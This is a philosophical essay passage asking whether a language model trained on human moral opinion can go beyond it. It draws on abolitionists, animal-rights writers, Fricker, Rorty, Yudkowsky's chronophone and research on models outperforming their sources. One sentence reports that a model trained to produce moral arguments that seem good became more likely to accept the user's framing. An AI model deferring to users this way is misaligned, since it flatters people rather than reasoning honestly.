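Jeremy Bentham made a similar argument without theology in a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He says the French have already discovered that black skin is no reason to leave a person at the mercy of a tormentor. In fact, French colonies still depended on slavery. Bentham adds that people may one day see that the number of an animal's legs is no better a reason. To anyone who draws the line at reason or speech, he replies that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby, and that the question is "Can they suffer?" This follows from his general principle that actions are good or bad according to the happiness and suffering they cause. He accepted meat-eating on the same principle because he thought that an animal does not dread its future and that slaughter could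 be quicker than a natural death.

Lewis Gompertz, a Jewish inventor in London, argued in *Moral Inquiries on the Situation of Man and of Brutes* (1824) that every animal has more right to the use of its own body than anyone else has. He gave up meat, eggs and milk, and refused to travel in horse-drawn carriages. He could draw on a fair amount of earlier dissent from the prevailing view of animals, and Parliament had passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, but he went further than nearly all the other dissenters. He became secretary of the new society for preventing cruelty to animals, and left it in the early 1830s after it declared itself a specifically Christian body.

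First-hand experience explains little here, because almost everybody had it. Horses filled the streets and butchers often slaughtered animals in public view. Agreeing with the arguments also doesn't always change what people do. Brown told Wiblin that he eats a lot of meat, even though he considers it ethically indefensible.

### The reformers compared

Every row of the table below shows some earlier dissent, though very little for Gregory, and nearly every row shows a principle that the reformer's opponents also professed. The reformers learned from cultures that contained minority criticism and principles at odds with common practice, so "existing moral opinion" always included more than the majority's view of slavery or animals.

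The entries under first-hand experience differ most, ranging from years as a slave to a few weeks of reading. No single kind of experience appears in every row, so it is hard to attribute the reformers' views to one special experience. An ability they shared with everyone around them, such as the ability to feel pain and pity, may still have made reform possible. The table leaves out the many people who had the same teaching and saw the same things but never dissented, so it cannot show that any of these inputs was enough to produce dissent.

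| Person | Accepted principles used | Earlier dissent available | First-hand experience | Own explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory of Nyssa (4th century) | Humans bear God's image, share one nature and rule only over animals | Origen and Stoic ideas of common humanity; family members who freed slaves | Lived in a slaveholding society | The meaning of scripture |
| Germantown signers (1688) | Golden Rule; bans on theft and adultery; liberty of conscience | Some Quaker discussion since the 1670s; disapproval in Europe | Saw slavery in Pennsylvania as immigrants | Christian duty, which they asked opponents to disprove |
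| Benjamin Lay (1738) | Golden Rule; Quaker pacifism | Burling, Sandiford, Tryon | Barbados; sailors' stories; shipmates who had been slaves in Turkey | The leading of Truth, or the Inward Light |
| John Woolman (from 1742) | Children should not suffer for their parents' crimes; universal love | Several generations of Quaker critics | Wrote a bill of sale for a woman | A pure principle that God places in every mind |
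| Anthony Benezet (from the 1750s) | Christian charity; natural rights | Wide opposition among Quakers | Taught enslaved children | Religious duty; his biographer stresses sympathy |
| Ottobah Cugoano (1787) | Biblical justice; natural liberty | British and American abolitionists | Kidnapping and slavery in Grenada | His own suffering, read in the light of scripture |
| Olaudah Equiano (1789) | Golden Rule; Christian equality | Benezet, Sharp and other abolitionists | Years as a slave at sea and in the West Indies | Experience, and God's guidance of his life |
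| Thomas Clarkson (1785) | Christian morality; natural right to liberty | Peckard's sermon; Benezet's book | None before the essay; papers and conversation at second hand | Facts he could not disbelieve, and later Providence |
| Thomas Tryon (1680s) | God's presence in creatures; Christian mercy | Böhme's mysticism; older writers against eating meat | Work as a shepherd; years in Barbados | An inner voice |
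| Humphry Primatt (1776) | God's goodness; mercy in scripture; no merit in colour or shape | Critics of slavery; a few sermons and essays on cruelty | Everyday contact with animals | Reason and scripture |
| Jeremy Bentham (1789) | Suffering is bad; the law should protect the weak from tormentors | Critics of slavery; Hindu and Muslim concern for animals | Everyday contact with animals | The principle of utility |
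| Lewis Gompertz (1824) | A right to one's own body; sympathy | Several decades of writing on animals; the 1822 Act | Everyday contact with animals | Reasoning from moral axioms |

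## What it means to go beyond the opinions one learned from

When Benezet began to write against slavery, most of the outspoken Quakers were on his side, but hardly anyone shared Gregory's view, as far as the surviving texts show. Both men rejected a view that dominated their society, but Gregory had to do much more of the thinking himself. A critic who denies that a trained system can go beyond existing opinion might have any of several achievements in mind, some much harder than others.

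Going beyond the opinions one learned from can mean siding with a recorded minority view against the majority. It can also mean applying an accepted principle to cases people had excluded, giving new weight to a fact everybody knew, or forming a concept or principle nobody had stated. One person may do several of these at once.

### Siding with a recorded minority

In the *Politics*, Aristotle defends slavery against unnamed critics who think it contrary to nature and a matter of mere convention. A student who had only Aristotle's book could still have found the critics' view in it, thought it over and decided they were right. The student would then have rejected the dominant opinion without thinking of anything that wasn't already in the book.

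A language model could easily produce the same result. If it matches the frequencies of its annotators' judgments, as in Talat and colleagues' argument, it has also learned the minority's view, and a developer could get it to express that view with an instruction or a little more training. But then the developer would have chosen the side, and the model would have shown no moral insight. A general rule of preferring minorities would not help either, since the people who defend slavery today are a minority. To match the student, the model would have to pick out one minority among many because that minority had better reasons.

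### Extending an accepted principle

In the 1920s, Canadian feminists argued that the word "persons", in the act that set the qualifications for senators, covered women. Rorty (1990), in *Feminism and Pragmatism*, recalls that the Supreme Court of Canada rejected the argument because nobody had ever read the word that way. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, later ruled for the feminists. The Germantown petition makes the same kind of argument about the Golden Rule, and Bentham's footnote makes it about the badness of suffering.

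Both courts considered the same word and the same history of its use. The Supreme Court decided the meaning by past use, while the Privy Council put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to exclude women. A model that had learned "persons" only as a pattern of past use would reach the Supreme Court's conclusion. To reach the Privy Council's, it would have to recognise that the exclusion of women had no good support, and apply the word where its training examples had not. Experiments on how models generalise can show whether they do this.

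Extending a principle is not always an improvement, though. American slaveholders extended one too, when they argued that the law's protection of property covered the people they held as slaves. The model would also have to tell good extensions from bad ones.

### Giving a known fact more weight

Miranda Fricker (2010), in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, imagines a schoolmaster who regularly caned boys a few decades ago. He took no pleasure in it and was not deceiving himself. Like most people around him, he thought it a proper part of school discipline, and perhaps good for the boys. People now call the same practice assault. The schoolmaster already knew that caning hurt, because it was meant to. The later change was in how much weight people gave the boys' pain against the supposed benefit.

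One could also describe this as extending the rule against assault to schoolboys, and in practice the two often go together. But the schoolmaster had a justification for treating boys differently from adults; he had not simply overlooked them. That justification lost its force only as people took the boys' suffering more seriously.

Such a change can happen in a moment. During the Second World War, some villagers were talking about throwing a Jewish girl of four or five, Renée Lindenberg, into a well. A woman who overheard them said, "She's not a dog after all," and the girl lived. The villagers could already see that Renée was a child before the woman spoke.

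It is harder to say how a trained system could do the same. Its training text records facts along with how important writers thought they were, and post-training moves its answers towards its raters' priorities. The system would have to treat some fact as more important than its sources did, and have a reason for doing so. Comparing cases can sometimes supply that reason. If a teacher who caned a colleague would be guilty of assault, then prevailing opinion already gives that kind of pain a lot of weight in some cases, and the system can ask why it should count for less when a teacher canes a boy. When there is no such comparison, people seem to rely on sympathy, or on listening to whoever is suffering. These cases give a critic the best chance of finding something that a system trained on text lacks.

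### Forming a new concept

The naming of "sexual harassment" in the 1970s is the standard example of a new moral concept, largely because Fricker made it central to her work on how people come to understand their own experience. *Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy 2023) retells the story. Carmita Wood, a Black single mother of two, started work in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. Five years later she became the first woman to be an administrative assistant there. The new job brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor, who would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers, or stand where she could see him and jiggle his hand in his pocket. She developed chronic arm pain from the stress. She applied unsuccessfully for a transfer and quit in 1974.

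When Wood applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left. She could say only that her reasons were "personal", and the official turned her down. She appealed and lost. In 1975 she asked for help from a former colleague, Lin Farley, and Farley's consciousness-raising group, where women compared their experiences. Every woman in the group had been through something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting about it and needed a name for it to advertise the meeting, and somebody suggested "sexual harassment".

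Fricker calls what happened to Wood at the benefits office hermeneutical injustice, an idea she first set out in *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (2006). It occurs when someone cannot make sense of an important experience, or explain it to others, partly because people like her have had too little say in shaping shared concepts. Wood could have told the official that the professor made her uncomfortable, but that would have described only how she felt, not what he did.

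Fricker also holds that Wood could not properly make sense of the experience herself. Clanchy notes that several commentators doubt this, because Wood knew enough to seek out a feminist group. Other critics object that Fricker ignores what women of colour had already done to resist harassment at work. If these critics are right, parts of the insight existed before the name did, and the group's achievement was to combine them into one idea that an official or a court could use.

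Qiu and colleagues conceded that data-driven methods have trouble explaining how a new concept could appear. A system would first have to find a common pattern in incidents that people had put down to flirtation, bad manners or personal problems. Machine learning looks well suited to this step, because pretraining is good at finding unlabelled patterns. The system would then have to recognise the pattern as a wrong and describe it in words that other people could adopt.

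The greater obstacle in 1974 would have been missing evidence. Many incidents of this kind never reached print, and Wood told the official that her reasons were personal. The women in Farley's group got their evidence by asking one another. A system could also ask people, but one that only read what others had written would have had little evidence. That is a limit on its data, and a human scholar who relied only on written sources would have faced it too.

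### Deeper understanding or new language

Philosophers disagree about which of these kinds of change makes up most moral progress. In *The Idea of Moral Progress*, Moody-Adams (1999) holds that progress in moral belief deepens our grasp of concepts we already have, such as justice and compassion, and that progress in practice means acting on this deeper understanding and building it into institutions. A totally new moral concept, unconnected to the ones people use, would make sense to nobody and so could not change anyone's mind. On this view, people who defend a serious wrong usually have the concepts they need but often refuse to see what those concepts imply, which Moody-Adams calls affected ignorance.

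Rorty, a pragmatist, thought that moral progress also needs new language. He says Kant and other universalists assume that people can already state every important moral truth, and make it plausible, in the language they have. Drawing on the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, he replies that members of an oppressed group may be unable to describe themselves as oppressed without sounding crazy, even to themselves. One of MacKinnon's examples is a court decision that let employers bar women from jobs as prison guards because women were so liable to be raped. The court treated this danger as a fixed fact about women and did not consider that the conditions behind it could change. Rorty thinks people need new words, or new uses of familiar words that sound crazy at first, to get past such assumptions.

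Wood's case partly supports both sides. "Sexual" and "harassment" were ordinary words, and the group could explain the phrase to anyone who understood unfair treatment at work, so Moody-Adams could say the group had deepened its understanding of injustice. But nobody could have worked out from the general idea of unfair treatment who typically harasses, how they get away with it and why their victims keep quiet. People learned those things from particular cases, and then widened their idea of injustice at work to fit.

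"Genocide" has a similar history. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to Matthew Congdon's book *Moral Articulation* lists it with sexual harassment among concepts that people once found odd and now treat as settled. The lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word in the 1940s from Greek and Latin parts, and he could explain the crime it named in older words. So people do form new moral concepts, but they explain them in terms of old ones. The abolitionists mostly used existing concepts, so their history fits Moody-Adams's view better than Rorty's.

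Rorty's account also has the awkward consequence that someone could come to a better moral view without moral insight. He says in a footnote that creative misuses of language are causes of a change in belief even if they are not reasons for it. Someone who came to a better view only in this way would not have come to it for good reasons, as moral insight in the sense that matters here requires. Rorty could accept this, because he gives up the idea that moral beliefs are true or false of some independent moral reality. He also acknowledges that new descriptions can change moral views for the worse, noting that under the Nazis it did not sound crazy to describe the destruction of helpless minorities as a purification of Europe.

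In *Feminism and Pragmatism*, a reply to Rorty's lecture of the same title, the philosopher Sabina Lovibond objects that nothing in his position favours feminist imagination and courage over any other kind. She quotes his admission that pragmatism is as useful to fascists like Mussolini as to liberals. Her objection is a good one, because even if moral progress sometimes needs new language, somebody still has to judge what people use it to say.

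The two accounts imply different difficulties for a language model. If Moody-Adams is right, the training text already contains the materials for most moral progress, and the danger is that the model also learns people's reluctance to use them. If Rorty is right, the sentences that matter will sound crazy at first, and post-training that rewards the answers people prefer will tend to remove them. A model can easily be made to produce strange moral sentences, but it is much harder to find the few worth considering.

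### Routine and exceptional judgments

Whether a moral thought goes beyond prevailing opinion also depends on when someone has it. In the paper about the schoolmaster, Fricker distinguishes the routine moral thinking of a period from the exceptional thinking of people who are ahead of it. She uses the distinction to decide whom we may blame. The schoolmaster did something bad, but he is not to blame if his place in history kept him from seeing it. A colleague who saw that caning was brutal but kept doing it is to blame, though he may have had excuses. We may also blame Henry VIII for putting Anne Boleyn to death, because the idea that a man should not kill a disappointing wife was routine in Tudor England.

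In between there can be a transition, when critics have begun to speak out but most people do not yet agree with them. Fricker thinks that a schoolmaster who complacently keeps beating boys during this time deserves our disappointment, though not our blame. She accepts that the boundary is vague, and wonders whether it would be enough for one boy, or five, or ten, to tell him he had no right to beat them.

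On this account, the same judgment can be exceptional in one decade and routine in a later one. A person or model that condemns slavery or caning today is making a routine judgment. To test whether a model can make exceptional judgments, one would have to ask it about matters on which its training text was mostly wrong or silent. The people marking its answers might well share the text's mistakes. They would also have to allow for bad innovations because, as Fricker points out, thinking can be ahead of its time and still take people in a worse direction.

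### The chronophone

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Archimedes's Chronophone*, uses a thought experiment to explore how anyone gets from a routine view to an exceptional one without knowing in advance where they are going. A caller today wants to give Archimedes good advice over a telephone that reaches into the past. The telephone transmits the thinking strategy behind the caller's words rather than the words themselves, so Archimedes hears whatever that strategy would produce in his own time.

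Suppose the caller says that women should have the vote, but is only repeating what modern culture recommends. Archimedes then hears what his own culture recommends, which is to install a tyrant of great personal virtue, like Hiero II, who gave Syracuse fifty years of peace. In the same way, if the caller says "The Earth circles the Sun", Archimedes hears "The Sun circles the Earth", even though the caller is right.

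The caller might instead argue carefully for equality before the law from premises that Archimedes would accept. But the caller knew the conclusion before looking for the premises, so Archimedes hears an equally careful argument that wealthy male landowners should have special privileges. Yudkowsky applies this to abolition. At some point somebody went from accepting slavery to rejecting it, and he argues that searching for ways to persuade people against slavery cannot explain the change, because anyone doing that already rejects it. This is a little too strong, because Clarkson was only collecting arguments for a prize essay when they convinced him.

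The result is different if the caller has at some time seriously suspected that the scientific method is flawed. When the caller describes those doubts, Archimedes hears doubts about deferring to authority. If the caller's doubts are shallow, the doubts Archimedes hears are shallow too. If the caller is only pretending to doubt, to lead Archimedes to the scientific method, Archimedes hears a series of Socratic questions in favour of deferring to authority.

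Simply recommending a good method also fails. Advice to explain nature by mathematical laws instead of myths comes out as a passage from Plato's *Republic* that makes fun of trying to learn by staring at a ceiling, because each is what the speaker's culture teaches about knowledge. Some commenters on the post suggested backing a view that a few Greeks already held, such as Democritus's theory that everything is made of atoms. Another commenter replied that this relies on hindsight. We know which ancient minority was right about atoms, but Archimedes would have had to choose without knowing.

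The thought experiment helps with premise 2 of the circularity objection, that what derives wholly from existing moral opinion cannot improve on it. People learn from their culture how to doubt as well as what to believe. Greek philosophers taught their students to question definitions, Quaker worship allowed anyone to speak against the majority, and Clarkson tested his sources by asking who had a motive to lie. So a view "derived from the culture" may come from looking up the culture's opinions or from applying its methods of criticism to those opinions. Premise 2 is nearly true of looking opinions up but false of criticism, because a method that can expose a mistake in one neighbour's opinion can expose the same mistake when all the neighbours make it.

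A critic may reply that methods are not opinions, so a reformer's views never derived wholly from opinion. That is a fair point, but it also applies to a language model if the model has learned those methods, and its training text is full of objections, cross-examinations and changes of mind. The model would have to use the methods, not just praise them. If it recommends open-minded questioning because everyone now recommends it, it is still repeating an opinion it learned. It would not need to feel uncertain in order to doubt, as long as its questioning could have ended in a different answer.

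The main objection to the chronophone is that its output is indeterminate. One reader wanted to praise space exploration, hoping that Archimedes would hear praise of seafaring. Another answered that exploration has brought modern culture centuries of success, so Archimedes might instead hear praise of whatever had done that for the Greeks, perhaps philosophy. Yudkowsky's description doesn't determine which he would hear. The economist Robin Hanson suggested encouraging inventions that make money, but Yudkowsky later decided that this might come out as praise for conquering enemy territory. A later reader concluded that the device could not work, because no unique relation connects present ideas to past ones.

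The same problem arises in the example about votes for women. One caller may believe in them because everybody does, while another may have examined the reasons for excluding women and found those reasons bad. Both callers say the same words, and many people could not tell which caller they themselves resemble.

This criticism of the chronophone is correct, and nobody could use the device to measure how original a thought is. Premise 2 is still ambiguous, because the ambiguity requires only that looking up an opinion and criticising it are different strategies that sometimes give different results. But the objection also makes it hard to judge a language model by what it says. If a model answers that factory farming is wrong, it may have repeated a view from its training text or worked through an argument, and the answer alone does not show which. To find out, someone would have to change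 the training text or the case and see whether the answer changes.

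## Whether a system trained on opinion is bound by it

Premise 2 of the circularity objection is that what derives wholly from existing moral opinion cannot improve on it. Much of its appeal comes from the more general idea that a system that learns by imitating people can at best equal them. Researchers have tested this idea on chess, invented facts and mathematics, where they can mark the answers, and found it false for several reasons. Some of those reasons apply much less to moral questions such as slavery than to chess.

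### How a model can outperform its sources

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) formally defines what it means for a model to outperform the people it learned from. Suppose that *k* people answer questions, and that person *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *fᵢ*(*y* | *x*). A reward measures how good each answer is, and *R*(*fᵢ*) is person *i*'s average reward on a set of test questions. A model *m* is trained on all their answers together. Transcendence occurs when *R*(*m*) is greater than the largest *R*(*fᵢ*), meaning that the model does better than even the best person.

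Their first result favours the critics. A model that imitates its contributors perfectly ends up with the average of their probabilities, (1/*k*) Σ *fᵢ*(*y* | *x*). Its reward is then the average of their rewards, which can never exceed the best contributor's reward, even with unlimited data. If three chess players find the best move 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the time, their perfect imitator finds it 60 per cent of the time. Talat and colleagues had this kind of system in mind when they argued that a model of annotators' judgments can only match the annotators' frequencies, and they were right about plain imitation.

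The second result concerns temperature, a setting that controls how closely a language model's choices follow the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. At temperature 1 the model follows them exactly, and at lower temperatures it favours the most likely answer. Usually, a temperature of *τ* raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a model has learned that 80 per cent of annotators call an act acceptable and 20 per cent call it wrong. At temperature 1 it answers "acceptable" 80 per cent of the time, at 0.5 about 94 per cent, and at 0.2 more than 99.9 per cent. Near zero it always gives the most popular answer, as a vote among the annotators would.

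Zhang and colleagues prove that if the most popular answer to each question earns more on average than the best contributor does, the model outperforms every contributor at every low enough temperature. This can happen even with a single careless contributor. For example, a player might know the best move in every position but get distracted 40 per cent of the time and move at random. A plain imitator would copy the random moves too, but a low-temperature imitator would play the best move every time, because no single blunder is as common as the best move.

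They tested this on games from the chess site Lichess. Each model learned only from players rated below some ceiling, and saw only lists of moves and results, without the rules or a board. The models then earned ratings by playing the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that ceiling.

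Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players' games, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and since they blunder in different ways, any particular blunder is rarely the most common move.

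To explain the failure at 1500, Zhang and colleagues measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, and found less variety in the data with the higher rating ceiling. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is something like a 1500 player with noise added, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. Players rated 1500 mostly miss the same things. They also warn that removing noise is no evidence that a model could produce "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

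Some moral errors resemble the weaker players' blunders. People judge in haste or anger, or favour their friends, but they err on different occasions and in different directions. A model that pools their judgments could therefore give steadier advice about a quarrel between neighbours than any one of them would. But on slavery, the owner of an eighteenth-century slave ship was more like the 1500 player, because he consistently missed something that most people around him missed too.

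### Pooling moral judgments

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can transcend its sources: denoising, selection and generalization. To test all three, they took a real network of facts and replaced the people and places with fictional ones, so that no model could already know the answers. Simulated experts, each knowing part of the network, wrote paragraphs about it. The researchers then trained a language model on these paragraphs and asked it to complete facts.

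The chess models relied on denoising. In the test of denoising, each expert could be right about as few as 20 per cent of the facts and hold random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts still got more than 80 per cent of the facts right at temperature zero. A vote among people who are usually wrong can come out right because there are many ways to be wrong about, say, somebody's birthplace, so the wrong answers are spread out and the correct one gets the most votes.

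A moral question often has only two answers. If the question is whether one person may own another, everyone who gets it wrong gives the same wrong answer. If 11 judges decide independently, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least six of them are right is the sum of C(11, *j*) × 0.6^*j* × 0.4^(11−*j*) for *j* from 6 to 11, where C(11, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* judges out of 11. This is about 75 per cent, so the majority is more likely to be right than any single judge. If each judge has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right about 25 per cent of the time, which is less often than any single judge. Both effects are stronger in larger panels.

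| Chance that each judge is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 75% | about 98% |
| 40% | about 25% | about 2% |

Using "right" here assumes only that accepting slavery was a mistake by some standard, and anyone who cites abolitionists as an example of improvement already agrees with that.

Pooling judgments can amplify an error even when only a small majority shares it, and acceptance of slavery was often much more lopsided than 60 to 40. If one writer in ten condemned slavery, a panel of 11 writers chosen at random would have a condemning majority about 3 times in 10,000. A model that imitated those writers at temperature 1 would still condemn slavery in a tenth of its answers. Lowering the temperature to near zero, which made the chess models better than the players they learned from, would here eliminate the correct answers.

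The figures for 60 per cent are also too high, because they hold only if the judges decide independently. If 101 people all take their view from one sermon, the majority is right exactly as often as the sermon is. Neighbours usually share schools, churches and economic interests, so a thousand of their opinions may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

Pooling opinion over a wider group can sometimes correct a local error. The Germantown signers knew of people in Europe who were horrified by Quaker slaveholding, so a vote that included those Europeans would have gone differently from one held among slaveholders in Barbados. Training a language model on text from many countries and centuries pools opinion very widely. But this helps only where the wider majority is right, and for most of recorded history that majority accepted slavery in some form. Today's models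 give answers condemning slavery, but most recent writing about slavery also condemns it, so pooling alone could explain those answers.

### Following the people who know more

The proof that plain imitation never beats the best contributor assumes that all contributors answer all questions equally often, but in practice lawyers write more about law and cryptographers more about codes. Because of this selection, a model trained on both groups can know more law than any cryptographer and more about codes than any lawyer.

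Abreu and colleagues state the condition for two experts, *a* and *b*. Let *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) be the rewards their answers earn on a given question, and *g*(*a*) and *g*(*b*) their shares of the training text on it. For the model to beat both experts, the average over the test questions of

[*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)] × [*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*)]

must be greater than zero. So the person who knows more about a question must, on the whole, also write more about it. In the experiment the facts fell into 5,000 subject areas, and in one version each expert knew only 1 per cent of all the facts. With enough experts, and with each of them writing mainly about familiar subjects, the model came close to perfect accuracy. Unlike denoising, this works even when the non-experts all share the same misconception, as long as they mostly keep quiet about it.

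Selection could therefore correct a shared moral error. Suppose that in a society of 100 people, 90 accept slavery and write one page each about it, while 10 condemn it and write 20 pages each. The critics have written 200 of the 290 pages, so the most common answer in the text is that slavery is wrong, even though most people accept it. Reformers tend to write a lot about the practice they oppose. Benezet published on slavery repeatedly, while most people who took it for granted had no reason to write about it.

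But the condition can easily fail. The people who knew most about slavery were enslaved, and hardly any of them could publish. Traders, planters and colonial officials could, and they had reason to defend their income. If the 90 had paid a few writers to produce 300 pages defending slavery, the same calculation would have favoured it. The condition doesn't distinguish a reformer who writes constantly out of conviction from a lobby that writes constantly for money.

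Clarkson selected his sources more carefully, by asking what each witness had seen and what motive he had to distort it. A model might learn to do something similar, because a text contains many clues about who wrote it and why. Even the chess models, which were given no names, formed internal representations that reflected who was playing as well as who was winning. But a model that can recognise a self-interested author may still give that author just as much weight, since training by imitation rewards it for predicting the author's next sentence, whatever the author's motives.

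Clarkson's question also differs from the moral one. Experience makes someone a better witness to what happens on a slave ship, and it is fairly clear who has that experience. It is less clear who is an expert on whether slavery is wrong. Slaveholders claimed to be, because they knew the plantations. To select well on the moral question, a model would have to assess the arguments themselves.

### Combining what different people know

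In generalization, no contributor knows the answer. One expert in the invented world might know who employs a certain person, and another might know which city that employer is based in. Neither can say which city the person's employer is in, but a model that has learned both facts could combine them to answer.

Abreu and colleagues trained a model on six million paragraphs of single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts, each within one expert's subject. Then they asked it for two-step facts that crossed from one expert's subject to another's. It got 34 per cent right, against 20 per cent for a method that only exploits shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37 per cent, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to more than 60 per cent. Accuracy also rose steadily with the number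 of two-step examples in the training text, so the model was learning both the facts and how to combine them from its sources.

These scores are modest, but they are enough to refute premise 2 as a claim about learning systems in general. All of the model's information about the invented world came from the experts, yet it gave correct answers that none of them could have given.

Woolman's argument about hereditary slavery has the same structure. His listeners agreed that innocent children should not suffer for their parents' crimes, and they knew that the children of slaves were slaves. He put the two together out loud, one step at a time, which is also the method that helped the model most.

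The parallel is incomplete, however. In this part of the experiment the experts wrote nothing false, and the model only had to find two-step answers that were missing from its training text. In a slaveholding society, people were told repeatedly in sermons, laws and newspapers that slavery was permissible. A model in Woolman's position would have to give one short derivation more weight than thousands of these direct statements. Abreu and colleagues did not test whether a model can do this, which is the ability that matters most for the comparison with reformers.

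Moral principles are also harder to combine than facts about employers and cities. If two facts are true, so is their combination, but a principle usually has exceptions, and people can dispute whether a case is one of them. The slaveholders' argument from the protection of property was just as short as Woolman's. This kind of reform requires a model to be able to combine principles, but that ability doesn't determine which one should override the other.

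Selection corresponds to siding with a recorded minority, and generalization to extending an accepted principle. Neither obviously covers the other two ways of going beyond received opinion, which are giving a known fact more weight and forming a new concept. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their three routes leave out what they call "skill discovery".

### Mathematics and the missing checker

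Two-step facts are a small achievement, and models have since gone much further beyond their sources in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model, Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge had guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann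 Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, so Claude could not have found a proof in its training text. It learned mathematics from people and then helped establish something no person knew. This is a much stronger counterexample to the general form of premise 2 than the invented facts, because nobody had arranged for the answer to be two steps away.

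The critic can reply that mathematics, unlike ethics, has programs that check answers. During training, developers can reward a model for answers that the checker confirms, and at that stage the model is no longer imitating anyone. During the search for a proof, the checker can reject a false step at once, so the system can try thousands of others. Afterwards, the checker lets people who don't trust the model rely on the result. No program can do any of this for the claim that slavery is wrong. A system that produced a hundred unfamiliar moral claims would have no comparable way to find the few worth keeping.

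The reply is that the reformers had no checker either. Lay and the slaveholding ministers both appealed to the Inward Light, and no test could settle which of them was right. Gregory had no mechanical way to check his sermon. If moral insight required mechanical confirmation, nobody would ever have had any. People who accept that Gregory and Lay saw something their neighbours missed therefore can't rule out the same in a machine solely because it lacks a checker.

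This answers the critic on searching and convincing others, but less well on training. Woolman didn't learn to reason by attempting millions of exercises and being rewarded for the correct ones. A model may have needed to do that to get beyond imitation in mathematics. The critic can then say that no such exercises exist for ethics, so the same model still only imitates on moral questions. Developers can reward moral arguments for seeming good, but the model in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, which was trained that way, also became more likely to accept the user's framing.

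Whether the critic is right depends on how far the skills a model learns on checkable problems carry over to moral ones. They should carry over to some extent, because parts of a moral argument can also be checked. Clarkson's repeated question, "Are these things true?", was about facts. Benezet compared the talents of Black and white children by teaching both. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises is a matter of logic, and someone could write Woolman's argument in Lean. Lean would confirm that hereditary slavery is wrong *if* children should not suffer for their parents' crimes and enslaving them makes them suffer for those crimes. It could not confirm the first premise, but Woolman's opponents already accepted it.

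Nearly all the reformers relied on principles that their opponents professed. A system that is very good at logic and evidence could build much of such an argument without a moral checker. Those skills would help much less with a disagreement like the one about caning, where both sides knew the facts and differed over how much a boy's pain should count. How to judge an answer that no checker can confirm is a question about moral standards more than about machine learning.

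### Models that stop at a date

The experiments on chess, invented facts and mathematics bear on moral reform only by analogy. A direct test would check whether a model trained on no text about a particular reform could arrive at it from what people believed before. Today's general-purpose models can't be tested this way on abolition, because their training text includes its history. Period-bounded models, which are trained only on text written before a chosen date, come closer to meeting the test's requirements.

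In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a language model with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), trained on 260 billion tokens, or word pieces, of English text from before 1931. They want to know whether such models can arrive at ideas from after their cutoff, such as the helicopter, xerography and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A moral version of the question is whether a model trained on text up to 1680 could produce the argument of the Germantown petition.

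Nobody seems to have asked talkie-1930 anything like that, but Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, asked it for moral verdicts. They were studying whether talking to the model changes how people today see the past, and they needed moral questions that would make sense in both periods. They took twelve from old opinion surveys and turned them into sentences for the model to complete with a one-word verdict and a reason of at most twelve words. The subjects included contraception, the death penalty, marriage between people of different races, and paid work for a married woman whose husband could support her.

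Talkie-1930, the model trained on older text, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. Talkie-1930 called the death penalty for murder "justifiable", and said the same of striking a child who misbehaves, because it "prevents him from doing worse". It called interracial marriage "unsuccessful" because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". As the circularity objection would predict, each model mostly gave the views of the text it learned from. But the researchers deliberately chose contested subjects, so ten out of twelve is not an estimate of how often the models would disagree on moral questions in general. The researchers also had to force GPT-5.5 to pick a side, because it had avoided doing so in 94 of 300 trial answers.

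The procedure was also a poor way to find dissent. Yakura and colleagues sampled each item 25 times and, when they chose one answer to represent the model, gave priority to the side it took most often. If talkie-1930 had defended interracial marriage in three of the 25 answers, even with excellent reasons, those answers would not have represented it. This was sensible because the researchers wanted the model's typical view, but someone looking for a reformer would want to read the minority answers.

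The model's verdicts agreed with the public's in the oldest available polls on five of the eight items that came from Gallup surveys. The three disagreements are not a sign of insight, because those polls date from 1936 at the earliest, one of them asked about a more specific case than the model's sentence did, and people published before 1931 were not a cross-section of the public.

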